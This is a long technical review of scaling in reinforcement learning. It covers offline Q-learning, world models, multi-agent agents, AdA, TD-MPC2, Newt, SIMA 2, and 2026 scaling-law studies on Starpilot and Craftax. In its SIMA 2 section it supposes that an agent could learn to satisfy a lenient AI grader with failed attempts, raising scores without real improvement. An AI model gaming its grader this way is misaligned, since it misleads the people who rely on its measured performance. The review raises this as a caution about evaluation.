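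The 47-point gap on the weaker recordings is much more convincing. Q-learning did far better than the average play in its data, while the Decision Transformer did worse than that average, even though it was set up to produce high returns.

The network pre-trained with Q-learning also transferred to new games. After fine-tuning on 1% of the recordings for each of Lee and colleagues' five held-out games, it scored 45% higher than the same kind of network trained from scratch. It adapted quickly through practice to altered versions of three familiar games, such as Freeway with faster traffic. An early attempt to learn an entirely new game, Space Invaders, through practice did not work well.

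Later work has made value learning easier to scale, but a larger network does not always perform better. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, trained one transformer to estimate Q-values and predict the next images of a game. The prediction task stabilized value learning, and performance improved with size. Their largest agent, with 150 million parameters, reached 78.9% of human level on 15 games with a tenth of the usual data. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, found that enlarging a transformer that estimates values can severely hurt its performance. In one case, the success rate on simulated control tasks fell from 46% to 6%. The larger networks concentrated their attention on a few inputs. When a training term was added to spread that attention more widely, performance improved with size.

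### One game or 26

A world model predicts what will happen after an action, so an agent can practice inside it instead of in the real game. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (May 2026), Kim tested how size affects these predictions on 26 Atari games. Each game had only 100,000 recorded steps, or about two hours of play. The recordings came from RL-trained agents, with many random actions mixed in at first and fewer later.

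Kim first trained a separate model for each game, at seven sizes from about 6 million to 300 million parameters, and measured how well it predicted recordings kept out of training. The effect of size depended on the game:

| Effect of a larger model | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | 12 | Assault, Boxing |
| Little change beyond a small size | 6 | Freeway, Seaquest |
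| Worse predictions beyond a moderate size | 6 | Amidar, Breakout |
| Better, then worse, then better again | 2 | Pong, Q*bert |

Kim suggests that the pattern depends on how hard the next image is to predict, which may have little to do with how hard the game is to play. The cars in Freeway move at constant speeds, so a small model can predict them. In Breakout, a tiny error in the ball's predicted angle soon puts the ball in the wrong place.

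The pattern in Pong is called double descent. Errors on new data tend to peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit all its training data, and fall beyond it. The same thing can happen when fitting a curve to scattered points, some of them slightly off by chance. A simple curve misses many points but follows the general trend. A curve just flexible enough to pass through every point has to bend sharply to do so, which causes large errors between the points. A much more flexible curve can pass through all the points in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one.

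Kim uses the threshold to explain all four patterns, but this explanation is less convincing for games such as Amidar. Kim places the Amidar models below the threshold, but most of them fit their training data almost perfectly, which would normally put them at or above it. The measured patterns hold even if the explanation is wrong.

Increasing model size had more consistent effects when one model was trained on all 26 games. Once the model was large enough to fit the combined training data almost exactly, making it larger improved its predictions or left them about the same on every game, including Amidar. The evidence is limited to three model sizes above that threshold, the largest with about 1.2 billion parameters. In a comparison on four games, models trained on a single game still predicted it better than a shared model with the same number of layers.

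The shared model also had 26 times as much data in total, which could have prevented the overfitting by itself. In a small test of this, Kim kept the total at 100,000 steps but replaced half of the Amidar data with Assault data. Predictions for Amidar then kept improving up to 48 layers, whereas with Amidar data alone they had started to get worse after 12. Replacing half with data from Gopher, another game on which large models did badly, helped much less. Variety therefore seems to help even without extra data, though two pairs of games are not much evidence.

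Better predictions led to better play in some single-game models. Kim trained agents entirely inside these models, and the median agent got 77% of the way from random play to the level of the expert whose play was recorded. In three of the four games tested, the model size that predicted better also produced the better player. But Kim did not train agents inside the shared model, so its steady improvement with size has so far been shown only for prediction.

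### Teams of agents

*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, September 2026) compared learning methods more directly by giving three of them the same underlying network. The methods were behavior cloning and two forms of offline RL, conservative Q-learning and Oryx. Teams of agents fetched goods in a warehouse, gathered food, connected points on a grid or fought simulated battles. The researchers trained the agents on 28 tasks and tested them on 34 others with no further training, often with larger teams or maps.

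On the warehouse tasks, the networks ranged from 116,000 to 13 million parameters. All three methods improved with size on both familiar and new tasks, up to about 6 million parameters. On the other three kinds of task, which were easier, the gains leveled off at much smaller sizes. Larger networks thus helped both cloning and offline RL, but only until they were large enough for the task.

Hidaoui and colleagues found that adding recordings of the same warehouse tasks improved performance on those tasks but helped little with new ones. Adding more kinds of tasks helped much more with new ones, even when performance on the training tasks fell. This fits Kim's finding that variety can bring benefits that size alone does not, although Kim measured predictions on familiar games rather than success on new tasks.

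The best learning method depended on the recordings. The scores below are for new tasks, and a score of 1 matches the agent that supplied the data for that type of task.

| Type of task | Cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Oryx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Food gathering | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Connecting points | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Battles | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

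Both offline RL methods clearly beat cloning in the warehouse, where the recordings had the widest mix of good and bad play. Conservative Q-learning did worst on food gathering and connecting points, where most of the recordings showed expert play. Hidaoui and colleagues suggest that the mix of data explains these differences, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

### Learning from poor play

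A cloned policy copies bad moves in the data about as often as they occur. A Decision Transformer can learn that these moves usually come before low scores and avoid them when given a high target score, but it needs examples of high-scoring play. Such examples were scarce in the first fifth of DQN's training, which probably explains much of the Decision Transformer's poor result on that data.

Q-learning can combine the good parts of different recordings of a game. Suppose one beginner finds a key and then dies, while another starts with the key and opens a door to a large reward. Neither recording shows the whole route, but Q-learning gives a high value to having the key, and then to the moves that led the first player to it. This is a likely reason why Q-learning did so much better than the recorded play it learned from.

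*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two further weaknesses of aiming for a high return. If the target is far above anything in the data, training does little to determine what the agent will do. The agent can also choose actions that did well only by luck. For example, one action might always earn 50 points, while another earns 100 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recording with a return of 100 shows the second action, so an agent that aims for 100 will choose it, even though it earns only 10 points on average. Accurate Q-values would favor the action that always earns 50.

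Q-learning still depends on what the recordings cover, and *Physical AI* (2026) points out that enlarging the value network does not remove this limit. If nobody in the recordings opened a particular door, the data contain no evidence of what is behind it, and the agent would have to open it to find out.

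## AdA, Newt and SIMA 2: practice in many simulated worlds

Three projects each trained one agent on many tasks by having it practice in simulated worlds. AdA, from DeepMind, learned by reinforcement learning on computer-generated tasks. Newt, from the University of California San Diego, started with demonstrations and then practiced 200 control tasks together. SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, is a language model that learned to play video games, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

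### AdA and its generated tasks

Atari offers only a few dozen games because people had to design each one. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli, Behbahani and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, which practices on automatically generated tasks in a 3D world called XLand 2.0. The agent sees through a first-person camera. It can walk around, carry objects such as cubes, spheres and pyramids, and push them with its body.

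A task combines a landscape, a goal such as holding a black cube, and a set of rules that work like simple chemistry. Under one rule, for example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. The software builds a single-player task in four steps:

1. It picks a goal at random.
2. It adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in order to produce the objects it needs.
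3. It adds up to ten useless objects, and dead-end rules that can use up something the agent needs.
4. It hides some or all of the rules from the agent.

This scheme allows more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks. The largest training pool contained 25 billion tasks, made by pairing 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 combinations of goals and rules.

Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so the researchers tested two automatic curricula, which choose what the agent practices next. The simpler one has the agent try a proposed task ten times. It keeps the task if the agent doesn't succeed too often, the agent's results vary between attempts, and they differ from the results of an agent that does nothing.

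The other method, prioritized level replay, keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions are worst. It measures the error at each step as

error = | r + γ·v(next) − v(now) |,

where v is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come and r is the reward it has just received. If the agent expected 5 more points, received none and now expects 2, the error is about 3. Errors tend to be small on tasks the agent has mastered, and also on hopeless ones, where it correctly expects nothing. Large errors therefore point to tasks in between. Both curricula clearly beat random selection, and prioritized replay did best when the agent had many tries at each task. The selected tasks also became more complex as the agent improved, although neither method aimed for complexity directly.

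### Learning without changing the weights

During training, AdA had between one and six tries at each task, and each try lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every try, but the agent kept its memory, so it could use what had happened in earlier tries to earn more reward in later ones. RL strengthened the habits that helped it do so, such as testing a rule and then using the result. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or learning to learn. In tests, the agent's weights stayed fixed and only its memory changed.

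In the test task Wrong Pair Disappears, for example, the agent has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one in the world at the start. Its input shows that two rules exist, but not what they do. One rule produces the cube when the right objects come together. The other destroys objects that the agent needs. The landscape also hides many objects and has drops that the agent can't climb back up.

On its first tries, AdA brings different objects together and finds either the solution or the dead end. A dead end ruins that try, but the world then resets and the agent keeps its memory of what happened. Once it has found the right combination, it returns to the same objects by a more efficient route, which earns more reward because the agent is rewarded for every moment it holds the cube. By the eighth try, it scores nearly as well as a version of AdA given additional training on the test tasks.

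With more tries, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. It could also use a demonstration during the first try, although it didn't copy it perfectly. Gato, by contrast, had gained little from demonstrations of new tasks. But AdA did not seem to plan its exploration around the number of tries it had left. It scored the same on the first try whether it had one try or eight, while an ideal agent might sometimes give up early reward to learn something useful for later.

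### Size, memory and the number of tasks

Bauer and colleagues varied several factors separately, usually with one training run per setting. Scores are relative to a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks.

Seven networks, with 41 million to 533 million total parameters each, were trained for the same number of steps. The larger ones did better on held-out tasks, and the gap between their score and 100% shrank roughly as a power law in network size. Size helped most when the agent had several tries and on the tasks where it did worst.

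However, the larger networks also used far more computing power. With about 2 × 10²⁰ operations each, the smallest network could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion. In that comparison, the best network had 141 million parameters, and larger ones did worse. Part of the extra computation came from running the large networks inefficiently while they played. When the researchers counted only the computation used for learning, the larger networks did better.

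A network with 265 million parameters in its transformer did much worse than one with 23 million when both started from scratch. It did clearly better after spending its first 4 billion steps partly imitating a smaller agent already trained by RL. As with Q-learning on Atari, a larger network helped only after researchers had found a way to train it.

**Memory length.** Increasing the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps (from 80 seconds to about nine minutes of play) improved scores, even with equal computing power. In a related experiment, agents trained with at most six tries stopped improving after about 13. Agents trained with up to 24 tries and a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour. A longer memory without the additional tries did not help.

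**Number of tasks.** Increasing the training pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion improved performance on held-out tasks, and the larger of the two networks tested benefited more. This is some of the best evidence that size and variety help each other, because the experiment varied both. But it tested only two values of each, and it measured generalization to new tasks, so it doesn't show whether a larger network reduces interference between the tasks it trains on.

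**Complexity.** In another experiment, when every task took place in an empty room, networks did worse as they grew beyond 42 million transformer parameters. With 4,000 different landscapes, performance kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size in that test. The two groups had different teachers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result resembles Kim's finding that larger Atari world models improved more reliably when they trained on many games.

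### AdA against 100 people

The researchers also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to 100 people, who first completed 23 practice tasks. Each person had one, two, three, five or eight tries at a task. AdA's median score rose with more tries at least as fast as the human score, especially over the first few.

People and AdA found different tasks difficult. Some people could use one object as a tool to push two others together, but AdA could not. Such situations were extremely rare in its training. AdA succeeded at combining eight objects on a small plateau without knocking them off. People failed this task, probably because the controls were too difficult. They also complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

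"Human-timescale" describes how fast AdA adapts to a new task after training. Training took 100 billion steps, more than a century of play, in worlds that followed the same basic logic as the test tasks. The human players had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of other experience. The comparison therefore shows that RL can produce an agent that learns quickly within a familiar kind of world, but not how AdA would cope with a different kind.

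### TD-MPC2: planning inside a learned model

AdA chooses among button-like actions, whereas *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) handles continuous actions, such as joint torques, by planning with a world model.

The model first compresses the observation into a short list of numbers, z. It then learns to predict how an action will change z and how much reward will follow, without reconstructing the full observation. To choose an action, the planner draws many possible sequences of actions and gives each one a score:

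score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·Q.

The r terms are the predicted rewards over the next H steps, and Q is an estimate of all the reward after that. Suppose a simulated walker can lunge forward for predicted rewards of 2, 2 and 2, but would end up off balance, with a Q of 3. Careful steps would earn 1, 1 and 1, with a Q of 10. Ignoring γ, the scores are 9 and 13, so the planner prefers the careful steps. It then draws new action sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process a few times. The agent carries out only the first action before it plans again, so it can correct for prediction errors.

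Planning also introduces a risk, because a search for the highest predicted score can select a sequence of actions simply because the model overestimates its score, much as taking the maximum in Q-learning favors overestimated actions. Hansen and colleagues warn that giving a learned model unconstrained control of a physical robot could cause catastrophic failure without additional safety checks.

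Every task has the same number of inputs and outputs so that one model can control different bodies, and the software masks those a task doesn't use. If one body has six motors and another has two, the second uses only two of the six outputs. The model also learns a short list of numbers to represent each task. Similar tasks, such as opening and closing a door, get similar numbers. The similarity seems to depend more on the body and objects involved than on the goal.

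### One model for 80 tasks

TD-MPC2 performed well on 104 tasks with the same training settings, but a separate network learned each task. To test a generalist, Hansen and colleagues used 80 tasks, 50 with a simulated robot arm and 30 with other simulated bodies. They collected 545 million steps of experience, ranging from random to expert play, from 240 single-task agents and trained five shared models offline on this data.

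| Parameters | Average score (out of 100) | Training time on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.0 | 3.7 days |
| 5 million | 49.5 | 4.2 days |
| 19 million | 57.1 | 5.3 days |
| 48 million | 68.0 | 12 days |
| 317 million | 70.6 | 33 days |

Every increase in size improved the score, whereas the original TD-MPC often got worse when researchers enlarged both the network and its data. Hansen and colleagues write that performance had not leveled off and seemed to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. The results only weakly support this, because each doubling in size added about 14 points between 1 million and 5 million parameters but only about one point between 48 million and 317 million. A larger model might still do better, but the gain could be small.

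The scores also don't measure how much a shared model loses compared with specialists, because 100 means a perfect success rate or the maximum return, not the level of the single-task agents. Shared training clearly helped in one smaller experiment. The researchers trained a model with 19 million parameters on 70 tasks and then let a copy practice each of ten held-out tasks for 20,000 steps. It scored about twice as high as a network that learned the new task from scratch in the same time. This comparison covers only short practice, and a specialist with more time could still catch up.

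This kind of fine-tuning can damage old skills. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) starts with TD-MPC2 models trained on 70 tasks and aims to teach them ten new tasks at once while preserving the original skills. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its kind in the mid-2020s, but lists transfer between tasks as an open problem.

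### Newt: 200 tasks at once

The shared version of TD-MPC2 learned from data recorded by specialist agents, so researchers first had to train a specialist for every task. Hansen, Su and Wang, who also developed TD-MPC2, tried to remove this step with Newt. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2025), they argue that earlier work had concentrated on single tasks or offline data, which reinforced the view that online RL does not scale.

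They built a benchmark of 200 tasks called MMBench. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses MMBench and describes ten families of tasks, covering robot manipulation, walking, navigation, classic control problems and arcade games. The benchmark includes some Atari games in a version with continuous actions. Each task comes with a written instruction and demonstrations, and images are optional.

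Newt first trains on the demonstrations, which give its world model a basic understanding of the tasks and suggest reasonable actions. It then practices all 200 tasks online, training a single network on the combined experience. The demonstrations make exploration easier, since an agent that starts with random movements may never reach a reward on the harder tasks. They also mean that Newt's results, unlike AdA's, don't come from RL alone.

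According to Hansen and colleagues, Newt outperformed a set of strong baselines across the tasks and needed less data. It also did well at open-loop control, in which the agent carries out a planned sequence of actions without checking new observations. This is a demanding test of a world model because the agent can't use new observations to correct early mistakes in the model's predictions.

Newt is good evidence that online RL can work on hundreds of tasks together. It had better multitask performance than the baselines, but this does not establish that one network could replace 200 specialists. The move from 80 tasks to 200 also does not show what the additional tasks contributed, because Newt added demonstrations, language and online practice as well.

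Newt adapts quickly to new tasks, but it still needs training on them. The researchers don't expect the released models to work reliably on unseen tasks without fine-tuning, according to the model card reproduced by AlphaNeural. The agent may lack the skill to do a new task even when it is given written instructions.

A later dataset makes such tests easier to repeat. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) introduces MMBench2, which has 427 hours of video from the 200 original tasks and ten new ones that researchers can keep out of training. Each action consists of one to 16 numbers. As with TD-MPC2, the dataset pads shorter actions with zeros and marks which numbers belong to the action.

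### SIMA 2: starting from a language model

AdA had to learn everything about its world from practice, whereas SIMA 2 starts with Gemini, Google's family of language models, which has already learned what a campfire looks like and that an ax cuts wood. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) fine-tuned a small version, Gemini Flash-Lite, to play 3D games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse.

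Most of SIMA 2's training data came from people playing games, with written instructions attached to their actions. A smaller set added reasoning and dialogue written by a larger Gemini model. After this imitation stage, SIMA 2 was trained with RL on tasks whose results software could check. The training covered three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3.

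Without the game training, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7%, so knowledge alone was not enough to play. In the training environments, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of SIMA 1, an earlier agent that followed simple instructions, and came close to experienced human players. A press report, *Google's SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to reason and act*, gives SIMA 1's success rate on complex tasks as 31% and the human rate as 71%. SIMA 2 was weaker at combat and gathering resources. Some of the human failures came from time limits as short as three seconds, and people did better without them.

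The game training also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. Compared with the original Gemini model, its scores fell by about 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science questions. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, which seems to understate the drop in science. The losses might have been greater if the researchers had not mixed non-game data into the training.

### Games SIMA 2 had not played

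The main tests of SIMA 2's generalization used two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. Its success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1.

These games are much further from SIMA 2's training than a new XLand task is from AdA's, because the screens, menus and rules all change. Some activities, such as gathering wood and building, are still the same as in the training games. Minecraft is also only partly new to an agent based on Gemini. The web contains a huge amount about Minecraft, so Gemini could probably explain how to make many of its items before it was trained to control a player. ASKA is a cleaner test because it came out in June 2024 and less has been written about it.

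People new to the games succeeded at about 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks on their first attempts. The researchers think SIMA 2 is approaching this level, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People ran out of time more often than the agent did and explored badly less often. They also learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, so their first attempts understate what they can soon do.

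The researchers also tried SIMA 2 in scenes from Genie 3, a world model that generates interactive 3D places from text or an image. SIMA 2 could navigate to objects in realistic streets and landscapes, although it had trained only in games and research environments. In The Gunk, a story-driven game, it completed the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving instructions. These demonstrations have no measured success rate, so they show that such transfer is possible but not how reliable it is.

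Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode", in comments quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He was open-minded about robotics, and said that the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

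### Practice that Gemini sets and grades

SIMA 2 can continue learning in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable in the current situation. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The researchers then train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeat the cycle. The model that proposes tasks can also assign more practice where the agent does badly. This curriculum is more flexible than AdA's, which could only choose from tasks that followed XLand's rules.

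In ASKA, the researchers first tested the process on a fixed set of tasks, such as picking berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed them all, and it scored higher on average than people who had hours of experience in the game.

That result calls for some caution because the same Gemini-based grader that guided the training also produced the scores. If the grader tends to accept a certain kind of failed attempt, the agent could learn to produce more of them, and its score would rise without it getting better at the tasks. The researchers had adjusted the grading instructions to match human judgments, but only on a small set of videos.

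A separate test gives better evidence that the agent really improved. After practicing on tasks that Gemini proposed, SIMA 2 followed a person's instructions through the early stages of ASKA. It got much further than the original version and built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether a player has built a shelter, so a lenient grader can't explain the shelter.

Practice in one kind of world also helped in another. SIMA 2 trained in Genie 3 on tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practiced. Gemini graded these attempts too, and the tasks were mainly about navigation.

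In its 2025 public announcement of SIMA 2, Google DeepMind describes the agent as a research project that still has trouble with long tasks, precise control and remembering what happened earlier. The company gave access only to a small group of academics and game developers.

### More distance, less control

The agents differ in what their developers scaled and in how much was new in the tests.

| Agent | What changed in scale | New tasks | Help with new tasks |
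|---|---|---|---|
| AdA | Network size, memory, number and complexity of tasks, tested separately | New combinations of familiar objects and rules | Several tries, no weight changes |
| TD-MPC2 | Network size, on fixed sets of tasks | Ten tasks from the same two benchmarks | 20,000 steps of practice |
| Newt | 200 tasks, up from 80, along with a new training method | Unseen control tasks | Fine-tuning |
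| SIMA 2 | A much more capable starting model, more training and new data | New commercial games and generated scenes | None at first, then self-graded practice |

AdA provides the best-controlled evidence on scale, but its new tasks were the most similar to its training. SIMA 2 transferred to tasks much less like its training, but it differed from SIMA 1 in its starting model, data and training method. Its success in new games is good evidence for starting with a language model, but provides little evidence of how much a larger one would help. To measure the effect of model size, researchers would need to give several sizes of Gemini the same game training and test them all on a game like ASKA.

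## Two 2026 studies that fit scaling laws to reinforcement learning

Two studies from October 2026 fitted scaling laws to reinforcement learning to try to predict, before a large training run, how good the resulting agent would be. One trained game-playing agents from scratch, and the other trained language models to use tools such as code interpreters and websites.

### Why scores are hard to predict

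In Starpilot, a side-scrolling space shooter, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of a level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more to average 15 or 20. The average score therefore rises unevenly during training, and its early trend predicts later scores poorly.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by replacing an agent's score with its intrinsic performance, the least computation needed to train a network of any size to that score. They found this minimum by training networks of many sizes. If averaging 10 points takes at least 10¹⁵ operations and averaging 20 takes at least 1.5 × 10¹⁵, then an agent that averages 20 is only 1.5 times as good on this measure as one that averages 10.

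Progress looked much smoother this way. The researchers tested three simple video games, a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and a toy task of recognizing handwritten digits. After an initial period of training, intrinsic performance I roughly followed

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E),

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of practice, and the other symbols are constants that differ from game to game. If the network is too small, the first term dominates and more practice helps little. If the agent has had too little practice, the second term dominates and a larger network helps little.

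The best network size for a compute budget C therefore grows as C^k, where k = 1/(1 + α_N/α_E). Hilton and colleagues estimated k at 0.40 to 0.65 for the video games and about 0.76 for Dota 2. The best estimate for language models, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is about 0.5. The RL estimates are rough, partly because Hilton and colleagues used snapshots from long runs instead of a separate run for each budget. They thought more careful work might give 0.5 in every domain.

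For the same compute, however, the best network for a game was smaller than the best language model, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Dota 2 also needed about 2,000 times as much practice as the digit task for a network of the same size. Hilton and colleagues suspect that the delay between actions and rewards explains much of this. When they changed the digit-task algorithm to spread credit for each reward over more of the earlier actions, the practice it needed grew roughly linearly with the number of actions.

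Intrinsic performance can help someone planning a larger run choose the network size, but it can't predict the score, because no earlier run shows what score the extra compute will produce.

### Elo ratings for single-player games

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to predict the agent's performance, the best network size and the best training settings. They trained agents on Starpilot and a much harder game, Craftax, using A2C, an established algorithm that learns both a policy and an estimate of future reward.

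Craftax is a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft with dungeons. It has nine floors, each with its own terrain and enemies, and 65 achievements worth between 1 and 8 points (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *Craftax*). The game generates a new world each time and shuffles the effects of its potions, so an agent can't memorize a solution. One of the designers needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run for the first time, even with unlimited time to think about each move.

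Craftax's designers first made every achievement worth one point. Agents that entered the dungeons usually died quickly and learned to stay out, so the designers made the harder achievements worth more. An average Craftax score therefore depends partly on how the designers assigned points, which has little to do with how fast an agent learns.

Elo ratings avoid this problem, but they normally come from games between two players. Zheng and colleagues therefore created contests between agents that had played alone:

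1. They reserved 1,024 versions of each game for testing, and every trained agent played them, as did an agent that acts at random.
2. For each pair of agents, they compared the scores on each version. The higher score won, and a tie counted as half a win for each agent.
3. They fitted a standard statistical model to the win rates, which gave every agent a rating, and shifted the ratings so that the random agent had 0.

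The difference between two ratings corresponds to a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400)).

Agents with equal Elo ratings each win half the time, and an agent rated 100 points higher than its opponent has a 64% chance of winning. A score of 30 against 11 counts the same as 12 against 11, so a large bonus can change who wins a contest but not how much the win counts. This probably explains why Elo rose more smoothly than the average score.

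Elo is only relative, though. A rating of 2,000 in Craftax doesn't show which floors the agent can reach, and it can't be compared with a rating in Starpilot.

### Predicting the training settings and the network size

The researchers began with the batch size, which is the number of observations the network learns from in each update, and the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the weights. They tried 49 combinations of the two settings on networks of four sizes at each of seven compute budgets between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations.

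The best batch size grew with compute (C) as C^0.39 in Starpilot and C^0.26 in Craftax, so ten times the compute requires a batch about 2.5 times larger in Starpilot and 1.8 times larger in Craftax. The best learning rate barely changed. To test these laws, the researchers fitted them to compute budgets up to 10¹⁶ and predicted the best settings for 10¹⁷. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings they found by searching.

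They then studied network size, measured as the number of operations the network performs per frame of the game. They compared several sizes at each compute budget C, the standard method, with ten runs per size. The best size grew as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about 2.7 times larger and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames. These exponents are fairly close to the 0.5 for language models, and they come from more careful measurements than those of Hilton and colleagues.

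Laws fitted to budgets up to 10¹⁷ also predicted the best network size at 10¹⁸ fairly well. The prediction was 3% too large in Craftax and 31% too large in Starpilot, where the network of the predicted size still rated only 8 Elo points below the best one.

### Ten and a hundred times the compute

For performance, the researchers fitted a straight line between the Elo rating and the logarithm of compute. The line for Craftax is

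Elo = 223.86 · log₁₀(C) − 1,987.

Each tenfold increase in compute should therefore add about 224 points. An agent with that lead would win about 78% of its contests against one trained with a tenth of the compute.

At 10¹⁹ operations, 100 times more than the largest run behind the fit, the formula gives 223.86 × 19 − 1,987, or about 2,266. The actual rating was 2,186, about 80 points lower. An agent with the predicted rating would beat the actual one 61% of the time, compared with 50% if their ratings were equal.

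| Game | Compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times more | 1,152 | 1,111 | 6 points too high |
| Starpilot | 100 times more | 1,393 | 1,312 | 11 points too high |
| Craftax | 10 times more | 2,043 | 2,088 | 6 points too low |
| Craftax | 100 times more | 2,267 | 2,186 | 11 points too high |

These are good predictions for RL. When the researchers fitted the same kind of line to the average score, it extrapolated poorly in Starpilot and didn't even fit the smaller runs in Craftax.

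The errors look larger when measured in compute. The fitted line predicted that a Craftax rating of 2,186 would take about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than half of what the run used. The last tenfold increase in compute also raised the rating by only 98 points, instead of the predicted 224. Part of the shortfall may come from the comparison, since the researchers picked the best of ten network sizes at 10¹⁸ operations and trained only one size at 10¹⁹. But even compared with an agent of the predicted size at 10¹⁸, which rated 2,063, the larger run gained only 123 points. Progress in Craftax may have started to slow, although one larger run can't establish that.

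A straight line must bend eventually in any game with a maximum score, because perfect agents can only tie. Experiments with language models suggest that small runs may not show when this will happen. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a 2025 study, fitted an S-shaped curve to how often a model solved problems it had not trained on:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

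R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, reports that the experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this curve with a straight line on a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were often almost identical over the first 200 steps, but later the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and coding leveled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and less so for coding and planning. If the same is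 true of games, a good straight-line fit is weak evidence that the next tenfold increase in compute will improve performance as much as the last.

### The Craftax record

The agent trained with 10¹⁹ operations earned 54.0% of the maximum reward in Craftax. The previous record was 20.6%, from an agent trained with *transformerXL_PPO_JAX*, a code release that adds a transformer's memory to a common RL algorithm. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports 18% for that agent. As recently as February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* reported that no trained algorithm was known to have got past Craftax's first four floors.

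Zheng and colleagues set the record with a fairly simple algorithm and much more practice, training their agent on 135 billion frames compared with 4 billion for the earlier one. At five moves a second, roughly the pace of Craftax's designers, that is more than 800 years of play. The result is strong evidence that scaling up can lead to progress on a hard game, but not that the agent learns efficiently. The researchers were trying to make the best use of computing power, and simulated frames take little of it to generate. A robot can't practice for 800 years, so its developers would need a different balance between network size and data.

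The compute was modest by the standards of language models, about a twelfth of what it takes to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and a twentieth of what each network used in AdA's equal-compute comparison. The laws held when tested over a wide range of budgets, but all of those budgets were small.

### When a smaller network overtakes a larger one

The trend in Craftax is smooth overall, but at low compute budgets the best network size fell before rising again. The larger of two networks did better with 10¹⁴ operations, the smaller did better with 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger was ahead again by 10¹⁵. Usually the best network size only grows with compute.

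Zheng and colleagues think a rule of the game is responsible. On most floors, the agent must defeat at least eight enemies before it can go down. On the first floor, the way down is open from the start, but it lies inside a mountain. Fighting is easier to learn than finding this entrance, so agents learn it first. Later they learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more, and they stop fighting because they no longer need to.

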